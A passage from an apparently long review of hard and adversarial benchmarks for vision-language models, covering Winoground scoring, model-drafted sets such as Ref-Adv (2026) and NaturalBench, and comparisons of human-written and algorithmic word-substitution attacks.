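|---|---|---|
| Caption 1, "there is a mug in some grass" | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Caption 2, "there is some grass in a mug" | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Write *s*(*C*, *I*) for the score of caption *C* with image *I*. Thrush and colleagues define three measures:

- The **text score** asks whether the model prefers the right caption for each photograph. It requires *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₂, *I*₁) and *s*(*C*₂, *I*₂) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₂). The example passes, since 0.30 > 0.29 and 0.25 > 0.23.
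- The **image score** asks whether the model prefers the right photograph for each caption. It requires *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₂) and *s*(*C*₂, *I*₂) > *s*(*C*₂, *I*₁). The example fails, because the second caption gets 0.29 with the wrong photograph and only 0.25 with the right one.
- The **group score** requires an item to pass both tests, so the example fails.

If the four numbers were random, each comparison would come out right half the time. The text score involves two comparisons between separate pairs of numbers, so chance is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. The same holds for the image score. The group score combines both tests, which use the same four numbers, so the two 25% chances can't be multiplied. An item passes if both correct combinations score higher than both incorrect ones. Of the 24 possible orders of four numbers, 4 meet this condition (two orders for the top pair times two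 for the bottom pair), so chance is 4/24, or 16.67%.

The table shows the first results in per cent for some of the models.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| UNITER-large | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
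| ViLBERT | 23.75 | 7.25 | 4.75 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

No model reached chance on the image or group score. These below-chance results follow from how the measures work. A model that ignored word order would give both captions the same score for any photograph, so it would never pass. A model that gives the same photograph the higher score for both captions always fails the image score. This seems to have happened often when both photographs came from the same series, since most models had a group score of zero on those items.

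The human results come from crowdworkers who saw one caption and one photograph at a time and said whether they matched. At least ten people judged each combination, and its score was the share who said yes. Pooling their judgments improves the human results, but people do worse because they can't compare the alternatives. All ten people accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs in its item, including one in which the child holds the glass at their side, and the tie counted as a failure. Thrush and colleagues expect people would do substantially better if they saw both captions and both photographs together.

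### Items that test something other than word order

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 items and found that 229 had at least one feature that complicates the test. Some had several.

| Feature | Items | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Not compositional | 30 | The shared words have unrelated meanings, for example in an idiom such as "fishing for compliments" |
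| Ambiguous | 46 | Judged alone, a caption fits both photographs or doesn't quite fit either |
| Visually difficult | 38 | The answer depends on something hard to see, such as a person's eye colour |
| Unusual image | 56 | The scene is unrealistic or very rare |
| Unusual text | 50 | The wording is awkward, as in "the water rests below the sail" |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The item requires outside knowledge, for example that lizards are cold-blooded |

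Some of these features probably come from asking experts to be creative. The "not compositional" items are potentially easier than the rest, because a model can tell the captions apart without working out who does what to whom. These are the only items on which CLIP beat chance on all three measures. On the visually difficult items, its image and group scores were zero, perhaps because the resolution it uses is too low to show the relevant detail.

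The three models that Diwan and colleagues tested in 2022 (CLIP, UNITER and LXMERT) also did poorly on the 171 items without any of these features, so the criticism does not fully explain their low scores. But the causes differed between models. When the researchers asked each model to find the right photograph for a caption among all 800, CLIP put it in the top ten 81.3% of the time and LXMERT only 26.5%. CLIP usually recognised roughly what a caption was about but then failed to tell the two similar items apart, while LXMERT often failed at the first step, before word order could matter.

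Diwan and colleagues also tested whether the overlap in wording was the main obstacle. To make the two captions less alike, they combined each caption's score with the scores of its automatic paraphrases. CLIP's group score rose only from 9.50% to 9.75%, and the other two models gained a point or less. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was connecting the text to the image. This evidence is imperfect because some paraphrases changed the meaning. One replaced the cat in "a human viewing a cat on a screen" with a lion.

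### Scores since 2022

Scores under the original rules have risen a lot. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) measured a group score of 69.75% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether an image showed what a caption described. They used GPT-4.1 instead of the newer GPT-5 because GPT-5 did not provide the probabilities this method needs. The leading models of 2026 would probably do better.

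Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, reports 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model. The figure rose to 66.0% when the model first picked out which relations in the caption were relevant to the photograph and then judged the match. That is a gain of about 13 items. Simply listing the relations in the prompt lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model, from 27.5% to 20.3%. (Bhattacharya gives chance for the group score as 6.3%, which wrongly treats the text and image scores as independent.)

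Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score underestimates models, and propose a different rule. It asks only whether the two correct combinations have a higher total than the two incorrect ones:

*s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) + *s*(*C*₂, *I*₂) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₂) + *s*(*C*₂, *I*₁).

The mug example now passes, because 0.30 + 0.25 is more than 0.23 + 0.29. Each caption and each photograph appears once in each sum, so a model's general preference for any one of them cancels out. Only two matchings are possible, so random guessing succeeds 50% of the time, up from 16.67%.

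| | Group score | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.67 | 50.00 |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 |

Much, but not all, of the increase for the two smaller models comes from the higher level of chance. With 400 items, random guessing would rarely score more than five points above or below 50%. If CLIP had solved all 30 "not compositional" items and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 54%. Its score of 60% therefore suggests that it had some information about which caption went with which photograph, and that the original rule hid this.

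Zhu and colleagues present GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above the human level of 85.5%. The comparison is uneven because the human figure comes from the original rule, the group score. Any item that passes the group score also passes the matching rule, so people would score at least 85.5% under the matching rule, and probably more. The matching rule also uses the fact that each photograph belongs to exactly one of the two captions, which the crowdworkers did not know. Under the original rule, GPT-4.1 was about 16 points behind people.

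The researchers also had models train on their own most confident matchings of the test items, without seeing the correct answers. This raised SigLIP-B16's score from 67.0% to 72.5% under the matching rule.

The way a model compares text and image can matter as much as the scoring rule. CLIP and similar models normally turn each caption and each image into a single list of numbers. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) instead cut the image into regions and the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog". They matched each phrase to its best region and averaged the results, without retraining the models. Average group scores for five models rose from 1–9% to 25–56%.

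They measured this on computer-generated scenes with swapped descriptions, not on Winoground, and the gains were uneven. Four of the five models got more than 90% of the colour swaps right, but none scored above about 20% on swaps of size or quantity, where chance is 16.67%. Matching phrases to regions helps a model decide which object is red, but helps less with comparing sizes or counting. On Winoground, *BEiTScore* (2026) introduces two relatively small models that consistently score above chance, unlike many earlier models of this type.

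## Sentences drafted by language models and checked by people

Four experts wrote Winoground's 400 items by hand. A language model can draft thousands of descriptions or questions for a few cents each, leaving people to discard the bad ones. Ref-Adv (2026) uses this method. It has the same name and task as Akula and colleagues' set of rewritten descriptions, but a model drafted most of its sentences.

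### How GPT-4o drafted the descriptions

Dong and colleagues wanted descriptions that a model has to read in full. Descriptions in the older RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ datasets average fewer than four words, and longer descriptions in other datasets often include more details than are needed to identify the object. They took photographs from COCO and OpenImages, kept those with at least three objects of the same category, and labeled each of those objects with a number.

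At first they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a complete description in one step. It tended to pile up redundant details, so they split the job in two:

1. GPT-4o picks the two most similar candidates. It lists two features that separate this pair from the other candidates, and four that separate the two objects from each other.
2. Given the target, GPT-4o writes four descriptions, each combining one feature from each list. It can state the second feature directly ("the one sitting") or negate the other object's ("the one not standing").

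The other object in the pair is the hard distractor. Suppose a photograph shows five dogs, two of them on a sofa, and only one of those two wears a collar. The phrase "the dog on the sofa without a collar" needs both details to identify a single dog. If a model uses only "the dog on the sofa", two dogs still match.

Three annotators checked each draft. They tried to find the object in the unmarked photograph, then saw the correct box and could reconsider. Finally, they recorded whether the description was correct and unambiguous, and whether the picture contained a hard distractor. A draft was kept only if all three agreed, and 18.7% were. Dong and colleagues do not break down the rejected drafts by reason, so we cannot tell from this figure how often GPT-4o misdescribed a picture.

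GPT-4o's share of the work cost an estimated $149 for 4,000 accepted descriptions, or under four cents each, excluding the cost of human checking. At an acceptance rate of about 19%, 4,000 descriptions require about 21,400 drafts and, with three annotators checking each draft, about 64,000 judgments. Drafting with a model therefore saves a lot of writing but requires 16 judgments per accepted description, compared with a little over two per confirmed question in AdVQA.

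Annotators wrote the remaining 1,000 or so descriptions themselves, after confirming that the photograph contained a hard distractor. Comparing the two kinds would show whether the model's sentences are as hard as people's, but the published scores combine them. The comparison would be easy to make for some models, because Dong and colleagues have released a subset of 1,142 descriptions that marks which ones people wrote, along with the answers of several models from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

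### Scores on Ref-Adv (2026)

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored between 88.9% and 92.7% on the three older RefCOCO datasets and 58.3% on this one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models on the full set of 5,000, at three levels of required overlap (IoU) between the predicted box and the true one. All the models in the table generated written reasoning before answering.

| | Saw marked candidates | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.75 | IoU 0.9 |
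|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 63.7 | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5-Flash | no | 59.4 | 35.1 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5-Pro | no | 59.1 | 32.6 | 14.2 |
| InternVL-3-78B | no | 58.4 | 47.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | no | 58.3 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 45.2 | 19.8 | 2.1 |

On the public subset, the best single model is Qwen3.5-397B, with 68.0%. Size matters little at this level, since the 27-billion-parameter model of the same family scored 67.3%. Written reasoning matters more, since the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason at length scored 59.5% and the ordinary version answering directly scored 47.2%. Crowded pictures remain difficult even for Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 56.6% on those with seven or more distractors.

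Scores on the subset and the full set are not interchangeable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.3% on the full set and 39.3% on the subset, although the 72B model scored 54% on both when answering directly. Negation is also more common in the subset, appearing in 40% of its sentences compared with about 21% of the full set.

The project page by Dong and colleagues gives two human scores for a random sample of the subset, 90.3% for "High" experts and 80.6% for "Medium" ones. The best single model is 22 points behind the first group and 13 behind the second. People missed 10% to 20% of the descriptions even though three annotators had unanimously accepted them. The annotators saw the correct box before judging the description, and it is easier to agree that a description fits a given object than to find the object unaided. Their check is weaker than the one for Ref-Adv (2020), where at least two of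 three workers had to click on the right object.

### Do models need the whole description?

Dong and colleagues tested in three ways whether their descriptions prevent models from using shortcuts. They scrambled the words, had a language model remove one randomly chosen descriptive detail, and replaced the whole description with "the one". The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy in per cent.

| | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
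|---|---|---|
| Original description | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| One detail removed | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| Words scrambled | 75.3 | 41.5 |
| "The one" | 38.3 | 21.4 |

The last row shows how well the model does by guessing which object is likely to be the target. On Ref-Adv (2026), its accuracy is close to chance, as the average picture has about five candidates. The model does far better on RefCOCOg, in part because its pictures have fewer candidates.

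Word order matters more in the descriptions in Ref-Adv (2026) than in those in RefCOCOg, when the loss from scrambling is measured as a share of what a description adds to the score. Using a real description instead of "the one" raises Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score by 36.9 points on Ref-Adv and by 51.6 on RefCOCOg. Scrambling the words lowers the score by 16.8 and 14.6 points, or 46% of the first gain and 28% of the second. InternVL-3-14B loses 13.7 and 13.6 points, which are nearly the same shares of its gains. Scrambled descriptions on Ref-Adv still provide about half of the gain.

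The deletion test is harder to interpret. If every detail were necessary, removing one would often leave two objects that fit the description equally well, and a model that had understood the original should then be wrong about half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. Some details may be redundant, or the model may not have been using them. A model that already guesses between the two dogs on the sofa does no worse when the collar is removed from the description. Dong and colleagues conclude that their set has far fewer shortcuts than the older ones, on which accuracy fell by 4.6 to 5.3 points in the same test. The difference is in the direction they claim, but one or two points is weak support for "far fewer".

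### Did GPT-4o have an advantage?

GPT-4o scored highest on a test that it had largely drafted. Because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are poor at drawing boxes, a separate program outlined and numbered the objects in the picture, and they only had to choose a number. Most of GPT-4o's rivals did not have this help.

The marks can't be the whole explanation, because Claude had them too and came last, but they may have helped GPT-4o. On a different benchmark, described below, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) found in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* that marking the target itself raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average. Marking the target is a much bigger hint than numbering all the objects, but the gain suggests that models lose many points by failing to find the object.

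There is general evidence that models do too well on tests they write. *Silencer* (2025) separates this bias into three parts: wording in the model's familiar style, topics the model is good at, and an answer key made from the model's own answers. The answer key contributed most. Human checking should remove most of the answer-key bias from Ref-Adv (2026). Style may not matter much either, since the descriptions are in English. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), a study of translation tests, found that the bias was weaker when models wrote the source texts in English than in languages they knew less well, because their English writing is varied and hard to tell apart.

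The choice of topic is more worrying. GPT-4o picked which objects to treat as similar and which features to distinguish them by, so the test covers differences that GPT-4o had detected. Annotators then discarded the drafts in which it had misread the picture. The remaining cases are ones that GPT-4o interpreted correctly at least once, and no other model in the comparison benefits from such a selection.

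Still, GPT-4o does not lead in every condition. Without written reasoning it scored 52.3%, behind InternVL-3-78B's 54.6%, and under the stricter overlap rules it trails the open models by around ten points. If drafting the sentences gave GPT-4o an advantage, it was too small to show in those conditions. Running all the models with the same marks on the human-written descriptions would nearly settle whether it did. The released answers can't settle this because they cover only Qwen models.

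### Newer models, and three models voting

The published scores for models from 2026 are mostly a little below 70%. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, measured 65.1% for Qwen3.6-35B and 64.7% for Google's Gemma-4-31B on the public subset. Small differences mean little, since Dong and colleagues give Qwen3.5-27B 67.3% while Sato and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. The newest closed models in these comparisons are from 2025, so the leading systems of late 2026 may do considerably better.

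*FORUM* combines models without training them. Three models from different developers each draw one box. Boxes that overlap by at least half count as votes for the same region. The system picks the region with votes from the most models and returns whichever of that region's boxes overlaps most with the others. With Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron, this scored 69.8%, 4.7 points more than the best of the three.

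Averaging the winning boxes did slightly better, at 70.2%. But under the strict rule that requires 90% overlap, choosing an actual box scored 37.2% and averaging scored 16.7%. Nemotron tends to draw loose boxes, and including them makes the average less precise. So the voting accounts for the gain in finding the right object, and the second step only keeps the box tight.

Voting works to the extent that models make different mistakes. Sato and colleagues found that, across eight models, errors correlated at 0.47 between models from different families and 0.63 between models of the same family. The correlation would be 0 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if the models failed on exactly the same items. In a second group of three models, a region was correct 85% of the time when all three agreed on it and 60% of the time when only two did.

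A correlation of 0.47 is still high. It means that models from several developers fail on many of the same descriptions, although nobody wrote them to fool any of those models. In 72% of the *FORUM* system's failures, none of its three members had found the target. These cases make up about 22% of the whole subset. Some of the items may be flawed, since even the better human experts missed nearly 10%. But flaws on that scale could explain less than half of the shared failures, and the rest probably reflect real weaknesses that current models share. One may be difficulty finding the other objects that a description uses to identify its target. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) broke complex descriptions into steps and found that the more than 20 models it tested had trouble locating the right objects consistently from one step to the next.

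Dong and colleagues included negation to make the descriptions harder, but Qwen3.6 did better on the negated ones, averaging 57.5% over the three overlap thresholds, against 48.7% on the others. A phrase such as "its color is not silver" may help by naming the feature that rules out the distractor. The pictures paired with the two kinds of description may also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negation.

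### NaturalBench: questions from confusing pairs of pictures

In *NaturalBench*, a language model writes questions instead of descriptions, without seeing the pictures. A program first searches captioned photographs for pairs in which CLIP and a second matching model, BLIP-2, choose the wrong caption for an image or the wrong image for a caption. The two photographs in such a pair tend to look alike. The search found about 2,000 pairs in the first batch, and people removed about 800 in which one caption fitted both pictures.

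ChatGPT then receives the two captions and writes two questions. The answer to the first must be "yes" for one picture and "no" for the other, and the answers to the second must be reversed. (A smaller part of the set is multiple choice.) Two people answer every question for every picture, with "unanswerable" as a third option, and an item stays only if both answer correctly. The English part of the dataset has 7,600 picture-question pairs.

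The method doesn't target any of the models that answer the questions, but its search selects pictures that confuse CLIP. Many of the models tested use a version of CLIP to process images, so the test may be harder for those models than for the rest.

Each test case has two pictures and two questions, which makes four answers. Ordinary accuracy counts each answer separately. Question accuracy requires a model to answer a question correctly for both pictures, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be right. A model that always says "yes" gets 50% on ordinary accuracy and zero on the other two measures. Random guessing gets all four answers right 1/16 of the time, or 6.3%. The table shows some results in per cent.

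| | Single answers | Both pictures | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 36.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 |

Most of the 37-point gap between o3 and people comes from the scoring, which counts only sets of four correct answers. On single answers, o3 was right 86.1% of the time, about 11 points behind people. If its errors were random, it would get all four right 0.861⁴ of the time, or 55%, which is what it scored. LLaVA scored 14.8%, well below the 23% that random errors would give, so its mistakes follow a pattern.

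The pattern arises mostly because the models repeat an answer whatever the picture shows. To measure this, the researchers adjusted each model's threshold for saying "yes" separately for every group, so that two of the four answers were "yes" and two were "no". GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6% and LLaVA's from 14.4% to 49.7%. The adjustment uses the fact that the answers are balanced, which a model wouldn't normally have access to, and it raises the score for random guessing from 6.3% to 16.7%. Even so, the models evidently had a good deal of information about the pictures that their unadjusted answers didn't reveal.

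Pairing also stops models from gaining points by answering "no", as BERT did on AdVQA. GPT-3.5, a text-only model, did no better than chance on *NaturalBench* even after training on half of its questions and answers. ChatGPT's part in the writing is also less of a concern here than GPT-4o's in Ref-Adv (2026), because ChatGPT worked from human-written captions and could not favour details that it was good at recognising in images.

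### Valid items that are too easy

People who check drafts mainly test whether they are correct, not whether they are as hard as human sentences. The best controlled evidence on difficulty comes from text-only tasks. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two reading-comprehension datasets, one about negation and the other about quantities. The instructions originally written for crowdworkers gave poor results. After several rounds of new prompts and automatic filters, 72.8% of the negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions were valid.

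The model also made small edits to passages and questions, as in a contrast set. Researchers who compared these with human edits generally preferred the model's edits because those followed the guidelines more closely. But the human edits were harder for the models that Gill and colleagues tested, so a team that measured only validity would have chosen the easier test. The tested models also ranked in a different order on the two sets of edits. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits followed the guidelines so well because the edits were simple.

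How closely generated questions match human-written ones in ranking models depends on which model drafts them. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found a correlation of 0.923 between the two rankings when Llama-4-Maverick wrote the questions and 0.742 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one case, GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that every model scored near 100%.

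Ref-Adv (2026) and NaturalBench avoid the worst of this problem because their difficulty comes from the pictures. Even a plain sentence is hard enough if another object in the picture almost fits it. But neither project rules out that people given the same pictures would have written harder sentences.

Mundra and colleagues reversed the roles for their benchmark, MIMO-Bench. People described objects in crowded scenes, such as "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white", and several models then interpreted each description as a check for convoluted wording. Their interpretations agreed for 85% of the descriptions. Other people flagged 6.9% of the descriptions as ambiguous or mismatched, and the annotators rewrote those. The test questions are about a property of the described object, such as its colour or material.

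GPT-5 answered 52.8% of these questions correctly on real photographs, the best result of any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model run on a low reasoning setting, answered 46.5%. People scored 89.3%, and always giving the most common answer scored 34.3%. The gap of more than 36 points between people and GPT-5 is wider than the gap on Ref-Adv (2026), but it can't be attributed to the human wording, because the scenes contain an average of 48 other objects of the target's category, by an automatic count, and the task has an extra step.

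### Help for the writers, declared and undeclared

A model can also make suggestions while a person writes. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues gave crowdworkers an assistant that proposed questions about a text passage, which the workers could accept, change or reject. Workers with the assistant were over 30% faster and fooled the target model more than five times as often. The workers still decide what to submit, so this keeps more human judgment in the writing than having a model draft sentences and a person only approve or reject them. The study was text-only, and its assistant was far weaker than the models of 2026.

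Workers may also use language models without saying so. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. Summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a model, so the share may be lower for writing questions about a photograph. AdVQA, AVQA and Ref-Adv (2020) appeared before ChatGPT, so their sentences are very probably the workers' own. Organisers collecting a set today would need to check that its sentences are human-written, for example by recording how the text was typed.

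## Human-written sentences compared with automatic perturbations

A language model can draft new questions, but most automatic attacks on text start from a sentence with a known answer and edit it until the target model answers differently. This needs no human labour if the correct answer stays the same, but edits often change it, especially when the sentence is about a picture.

### How an algorithm edits a sentence

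TextFooler, a widely used attack, first estimates how much each word contributes to the target model's output. Starting with the most important words, it then substitutes others with similar meanings and the same part of speech. A second model compares the whole text before and after each change, so TextFooler can choose the replacement that alters the meaning least. It stops when the target model's answer changes. The attack requires access only to the target model's outputs.

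Other attacks find their replacements differently. SememePSO picks words that share a sememe, a minimal unit of meaning, and searches through combinations of them using particle swarm optimisation. Genetic keeps a population of edited texts and adds changes until one succeeds. BAE hides a word and uses BERT to suggest others that would fit the gap. Sears paraphrases whole sentences by back-translation, translating a question into another language and back again.

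All these methods assume that the edit doesn't change the correct answer. The algorithm has no way to check this, so it counts any departure from the original answer as a mistake. Thesauruses and language models can identify words that tend to mean the same thing, but they do so without using the photograph.

Li and colleagues, who tried three of these methods on visual questions, give the example of "window" and "skylights". A writer describing a house might use either word, but in a photograph of a room, the windows are in the walls and the skylights are in the roof. "How many windows are there?" might then have the answer 4 and "How many skylights are there?" the answer 0. A model that answers 0 to the second question is right, but the algorithm counts the changed answer as a successful attack.

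### The comparison in AVQA

Li and colleagues ran Sears, TextFooler and SememePSO on all the questions about 5,000 COCO photographs and compared the results with their workers' attacks over three rounds. The workers' success rate is the validated error rate.

| | Success rate (%) | Mean tries | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (AVQA) | 38.1 | 1.6 | – | – |
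| Sears | 11.6 | 3.0 | 69.1 | 63.0 |
| TextFooler | 1.4 | 39.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| SememePSO | 88.6 | 35.9 | 84.9 | 12.5 |

SememePSO appears to have done best, but it only attacks questions of more than ten words and left 94.8% of them alone. Its 88.6% therefore comes to about 4.6% of all the questions. People succeeded far more often than any of the algorithms on the full range of questions, and in fewer tries. (Both human figures are somewhat doubtful, for the reasons given earlier.)

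The success rates don't measure the same thing, however. An algorithm succeeds only when it changes the model's answer, while a worker succeeds with any question the model gets wrong, even an ordinary one. The model scored 69.1% on the unedited questions, so it lost about 31% of the available credit before anyone attacked it, and 37% after Sears reworded the questions. The workers' 38.1% is much less impressive beside those figures than beside Sears's 11.6%. Even this comparison is rough, because the workers saw different images and other people confirmed their successes, whereas nobody checked the algorithms' successes in the same way. Li and colleagues report that the generated questions were often invalid, but they give no percentage.

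People and algorithms also had different tasks. An algorithm that starts from "Does the cat look happy?" might produce "Does the cat seem glad?", but it will never produce a question about how many cartoon drawings are on the cat's tie. The workers could ask about any part of the picture, which is why so many of their questions involve counting, small objects and relations. The comparison therefore shows that people find more of a VQA model's errors per attempt, but not whether they are better than algorithms at rewording.

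### A model trained to resist perturbations

If both kinds of attack exposed the same weakness, a model trained to resist automatic perturbations should also do better on human-written questions. Comparing VILLA with UNITER partly tests this. The two models have the same design, but during VILLA's training an algorithm adds small, error-causing perturbations to the numbers that represent the words and image regions, and the model must learn to answer correctly despite them. The table shows both models' percentage accuracy on the two human-written test sets.

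| | AdVQA | AVQA, after ordinary training | AVQA, after adding all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, smaller version | 27.56 | 18.81 | 24.10 |
| VILLA, smaller version | 27.55 | 19.68 | 26.08 |
| UNITER, larger version | 29.66 | 20.55 | 24.78 |
| VILLA, larger version | 28.59 | 20.42 | 25.32 |

On AdVQA, the smaller VILLA did no better than UNITER and the larger one did about a point worse. On AVQA, the smaller VILLA led UNITER by 0.9 points after ordinary training, but the workers had attacked UNITER and not VILLA, so the test set contains questions chosen because UNITER failed on them. BUTD, which the workers didn't attack either, scored 19.71% without adversarial training, the same as VILLA. VILLA's two-point lead after training on AVQA's own questions is more likely to be real, since neither BUTD nor ClipBERT reached VILLA's 26.08%. It is still small compared with the 52-point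 gap between VILLA and people.

Li and colleagues say the benefit is small because VILLA's perturbations hardly change the mix of question types and objects in the training data. The perturbations teach the model to give the same answer when its input changes slightly, which is useful if that answer was already right. If the model can't read the name on a boat, this training makes its wrong answer more consistent but doesn't correct it.

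Sheng and colleagues suggest that VILLA may withstand statistically generated attacks but remain vulnerable to human ones. Their results support only the claim about human attacks, because neither they nor Li and colleagues report how VILLA performed on automatically edited text. The results do show that training VILLA to resist small perturbations gave it little protection against new questions.

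### People and algorithms given the same job

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, made the comparison fairer by restricting people to the kind of edit an algorithm makes. Crowdworkers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to keep the review natural and its meaning unchanged. The screen highlighted the most influential words and showed how each change affected the model's prediction. Forty-three workers attacked 170 reviews, then four algorithms attacked the same reviews, and other people rated the results.

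| | Reviews that fooled the model (%) | Of these, reviews whose sentiment survived (%) | Mean queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2 | 86 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 82 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 140,956 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of reviews on which an attacker both fooled the model and preserved the sentiment. People had the lowest share, at about 28%, compared with 33% for Genetic, 35% for BAE, 82% for SememePSO and 92% for TextFooler. These products are approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts that readers rated as exactly neutral. Workers had fooled the model 86% of the time in a practice task that didn't require them to preserve the meaning, so that requirement made the job difficult. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse than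 the crowdworkers.

People's main advantage, according to Mozes and colleagues, is that they needed far fewer queries. This helps only where queries are expensive. The workers spent an average of 111 minutes on four reviews, or nearly half an hour per review. The query count also leaves out the queries that produced the highlighting, and people couldn't have made thousands of attempts even if more attempts would have helped.

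TextFooler fooled this classifier on nearly every review, but it succeeded on only 1.4% of Li and colleagues' questions. The length of the texts probably explains much of the difference. In one review, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", and readers still rated the review as very negative, presumably because the rest of it made the verdict clear. A question of six or seven words has few words to replace and no surrounding text to preserve the meaning if a replacement goes wrong.

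In a more recent experiment, reported in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), people and the language model Llama 3.3 freely rewrote accounts of personal events. They had to change the verdict of a classifier that tries to distinguish true accounts from invented ones, while keeping each account's meaning and approximate length. Both received the same instructions, had up to ten attempts, and saw the classifier's confidence after each one.

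People succeeded in making a true account look invented 52.2% of the time and in making an invented account look true 52.7% of the time. Llama's success rates were 4.2% and 90.6%. The researchers' analysis of the wording suggests that in both tasks Llama made general changes that the classifier associates with truth, while people used the cues to deception more selectively. Averaging over the two tasks would make the two attackers look about equally good.

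Llama also needed fewer attempts than people to reach its best result, 3.0 on average compared with 4.5, so people's efficiency in Mozes and colleagues' study doesn't carry over to this kind of attacker. People again preserved meaning less well. Independent readers judged how well each rewrite fitted a summary of the original account, and the researchers discarded the 70 worst of the 293 human rewrites on this ground, but none of Llama's. (They had already excluded 52 of Llama's 330 attacks because they contained rewrites that were too short.)

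Both experiments use only text, and neither classifier resembles a model that answers questions about photographs. Still, the experiments give no reason to think that people are generally better than automatic methods at rewording a text while keeping its meaning. In AVQA, people could also change what the question was about.

### How often the meaning survives

Most developers of automatic attacks have tested the validity of their output on only a few readers or none. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy recruited 378 people to read more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. All the altered texts had fooled a sentiment classifier.

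Readers gave 71.86% of the altered texts the intended label, compared with 88.78% of the originals. The attacks therefore account for about 17 points of the errors, and the other 11 reflect reviews whose sentiment was already unclear. Results varied too much between methods to support a general claim that automatic attacks are invalid or that they preserve meaning. For BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, the figure was only 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It was 85.9% for TextFooler and 87.5% for the best attack, IGA, which is not significantly worse than the originals.

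These texts had at most 50 words, and a comparison with Mozes and colleagues' reviews supports the idea that short texts are harder to edit without changing the label. BAE preserved the label in 82% of the earlier reviews and 55.4% of these texts. SememePSO fell from 82% to 63.5% and TextFooler from 93% to 85.9%, while Genetic hardly changed. The studies also chose texts and collected ratings differently, so length may not be the whole explanation. Visual questions are even shorter, and the picture adds ways for a synonym to be wrong, so their figures would probably be lower. Nobody seems to have measured this on the same scale.

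Readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. A model's failure on artificial-looking wording is weaker evidence of how it will respond to ordinary users, though an awkward question can still be fair if people can answer it.

Automatic similarity measures do not reliably catch edits that change a sentence's meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a contest for attacks meant to change a classifier's decision without changing the message. In manual scoring, only 11% of the examples preserved the meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores had suggested. The developers judged a subset less severely but still found that about half of its examples introduced false information, such as by changing "professional athlete" to "professional maid".

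### Sentences on which two models disagree

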